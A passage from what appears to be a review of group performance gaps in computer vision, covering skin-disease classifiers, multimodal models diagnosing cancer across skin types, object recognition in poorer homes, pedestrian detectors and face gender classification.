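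Kunwor and colleagues also found an example of features that do not suit the task. They measured how much more often than chance an image's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding shared its diagnosis. For the cancer network, the difference was 42 percentage points on familiar conditions and 6 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar ones, DINOv3, a general image model with no training in dermatology, reached 16, and DermLIP, which was trained on a broad range of skin images and text, reached 23. Learning to separate moles from melanomas apparently led the cancer network to discard differences that separate eczema from ringworm. The models also differed in design and amount of training, which may explain part of the result.

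Differences in how common a disease is can also create an apparent gap. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) tested networks trained on HAM10000 with 165 images from Bogotá. Overall accuracy was about the same as on the original data, but precision, the share of "malignant" verdicts that were correct, differed clearly between lighter and darker skin. Precision depends on how many patients have cancer:

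precision = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a network flags 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones in each of two groups. If 40% of lesions are malignant in the first group and 15% in the second, its precision is 73% in the first and 41% in the second, although it is equally good at recognising cancer in both.

In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, Aggarwal (2021) trained one network on 150 images of light skin and another on 150 images of darker skin. The second network was less accurate on darker skin than the first was on light skin. However, the networks detected 9 and 8 of 15 melanomas, so their sensitivity differed by one image.

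In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) added generated images to training sets in which one sex was underrepresented. On photographs from a new population, sensitivity to high-risk skin conditions rose by 63.5% relative to the baseline, and the gap between the sexes narrowed. Repeating images of the underrepresented sex more often narrowed the gap only slightly. The generator had also learned from unlabelled images of other populations, so it could add variety missing from the labelled set. The researchers did not report a similar test for skin tone.

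### General-purpose models and skin disease

Models that accept both images and text have learned from far more varied material than specialised skin classifiers. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Daneshjou and colleagues' 656 photographs in February and March 2026. Each model was asked for the three most likely diagnoses. The correct diagnosis earned 3 points if ranked first, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if absent. The table shows average scores for malignant lesions.

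| Skin type | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | 1.37 | 2.10 |
| III–IV | 1.45 | 2.09 |
| V–VI | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Gemini was more accurate than ChatGPT overall and far better at diagnosing cancers on light and medium skin. On dark skin it was no better, so its gap between the lightest and darkest groups was twice as large as ChatGPT's. Some cancers on dark skin had only a rough match among the light-skinned patients, and rarer diseases may account for part of the gap.

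Gemini's lead was also partly due to suggesting cancer more often. It included a malignant diagnosis for 81% of malignant lesions and 77% of benign ones, compared with 67% and 58% for ChatGPT. These rates give a d′ of 0.15 for Gemini and 0.26 for ChatGPT, so by this measure neither model was much better than guessing at telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

The experiment also tested whether telling the models the patient's skin type helps. Giving them the correct type did not significantly improve accuracy, which resembles the failure of individuation instructions in people. When given a skin type from the opposite end of the scale, ChatGPT dropped the correct cancer from its list in ten cases and added it in two (p = 0.043).

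*Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) found that SkinGPT-4, a dermatology model, performed less well on darker skin. *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant in Diagnosis and Management* tested an assistant that also collects a patient's history. Its diagnoses were equally accurate across skin tones, but its treatment advice was worse for patients with darker skin, a gap that a test of diagnosis alone would have missed.

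### Household objects in poorer homes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in homes around the world, each listed with the household's income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used it to test five commercial systems and one trained on public data. An answer counted as correct if any of a system's first five guesses matched the label. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500, and 15 to 20 percentage points lower in Somalia or Burkina Faso than in the United States.

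These error gaps have several overlapping causes. Popular training sets contain few photographs from Africa, India, China or South-East Asia. Household objects also vary in form and setting; for example, soap may be a bar in one home and a pump bottle in another, and a toothbrush may appear outside a bathroom. Developers usually gather images by searching in English, and a search for "wedding" or "spices" returns different images in English than in Hindi.

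Better models have not reliably narrowed the gap. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) compared nearly 100 models and found that the gap between regions was more than three times as large in the best as in the weakest. Even versions of CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, had gaps of 7% to 20%. Some of this growth is expected, because a model that recognises very little cannot have a large gap. But the paper *STAMP* (2026) also found that better models gained more accuracy on richer households than on poorer ones.

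Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested whether much more data would help. They trained the same model on 1, 10 or 100 billion unique image-text pairs, using the same amount of computation each time. The table gives error rates on ImageNet, a standard object recognition test, and on two Dollar Street tasks.

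| Image–text pairs | ImageNet objects | Dollar Street objects | Dollar Street locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29.6% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| 10 billion | 25.6% | 48.6% | 59.1% |
| 100 billion | 24.9% | 47.4% | 53.7% |

With a hundred times as much data, the model became much better at guessing where a photograph came from, but only slightly better at naming what was in it. Wang and colleagues also estimated how low each error rate would fall with unlimited training, and for Dollar Street objects it was about 44% for all three datasets. That floor behaves like the δ term in the earlier formula for group error, the part that more data does not remove. They do report, though, that the largest dataset reduced differences in error between groups. They also report that filtering web data for quality tends to remove images from less represented cultures.

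Part of the error gap between rich and poor homes may come from the labels. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used AI models to compare Dollar Street's labels with the objects in the photographs, and found a mismatch in 38% of images on average. A straw mat was labelled "bed", a clay pot for keeping food cool was labelled "refrigerator", and charcoal that a family in Malawi used to clean their teeth was labelled "toothpaste". A model that correctly recognises the charcoal is marked wrong. If, for example, such labels affected 30% of images from poor homes and 5% from rich ones, a model that recognised every object would still show an error gap of 25 percentage points.

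Nwatu and colleagues therefore described each object by its function, such as "an object that provides a place to sleep", and used CLIP to find the matching photographs. The gap between the shares it found for richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points, and by 11 in a newer model, SigLIP 2. But CLIP found fewer of the right photographs overall, partly because it responded to single nouns and returned plates when the description was of something that cleans dishes. Using the name and the function together worked better, raising the share found for poorer homes and lowering it slightly for richer ones. Nobody retrained the models, so they could already recognize more of these objects than tests with the original labels had shown.

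### Pedestrians and children

A pedestrian detector only has to find a person in the image. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern labelled the skin tone of pedestrians in American driving footage and found that standard detectors were better at detecting those with lighter skin. Neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the difference. Giving darker-skinned pedestrians more weight in the training objective reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

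Age seems to matter more than skin tone. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The difference between dark and light skin was 7.5 points and grew in dim, low-contrast scenes, which suggests that image capture contributes. The skin-tone gap is less certain because the study had only 3,500 labels for skin tone, compared with about 20,000 for age.

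Children may also be harder to detect because they are small. A child 1.1 metres tall standing 20 metres from the camera takes up about as many pixels from head to foot as a 1.75-metre adult at 32 metres. Training on more photographs of children could teach a detector their proportions and movements, but a sharper camera may be the only way to capture the detail lost at small sizes. Comparing error rates for children and adults of the same height in pixels would separate the effect of size from the effect of having too few children in the training data.

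People recognize faces near their own age better than other faces, which is known as the other-age effect, and face recognition models show a similar pattern with children's faces. Guy and colleagues found a gap on babies' faces in networks trained on adults, and NIST's 2019 test found more false matches among children and elderly people than among middle-aged adults. Both results come from identity tasks, so uneven experience could explain them.

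Gender classification is different, because children's faces contain less of the relevant information. Beards, heavier brows and broader jaws appear only at puberty. The network that Bahiru and colleagues trained on BalancedFace labelled 80% of girls aged three to nine correctly but only 55% of boys, barely better than chance. It averaged 67.5% for these children and 77.5% for people in their twenties, a gap of 10 points. Training on FairFace instead gave a gap of 8.5 points, so filling in the missing ages did not narrow the gap. For infants up to age two, the BalancedFace network was right 68% of the time for both sexes.

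### Which findings from faces carry over

Exposure also matters for images other than faces. In skin cancer detection, a few hundred photographs closed a measured gap, which fits the earlier calculation that an underrepresented group may need far fewer examples than an equal share. Balancing the groups was again unreliable on its own, and in gender classification it mostly changed the criterion. Developers who report only each group's accuracy could easily mistake that change for better discriminability.

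The skin cancer network's poor results on other diseases suggest that narrow training is a danger in other vision tasks too. But the remedy can be simpler when the original training was broad. Rikhye and colleagues added examples of rarer conditions and retrained only the final layer of their model, which raised accuracy from 74% to 86% on photographs taken by clinicians. Retraining the whole network did no better. In the face experiments, where the network had learned its features mainly from White faces, training the final layer on balanced data still left a gap.

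Individuation has no obvious role in these tasks. A dermatologist can diagnose a rash without recognising the patient, and learning to tell individual pedestrians apart would not obviously help a driving system detect them. The nearest equivalent is practice at the distinctions the task requires, such as telling eczema from ringworm on dark skin.

The crossover remains largely untested outside faces. Aggarwal trained separate networks on light and darker skin but tested each only on its own group, so the experiment could not show whether the advantage would switch. Testing both networks on both groups would show this, if the diagnoses were equally reliable for both. A similar test on household objects would first require people who use the objects to check the labels. Otherwise, a network trained entirely on photographs from poor homes would be marked wrong for correctly identifying a mislabeled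 clay pot.
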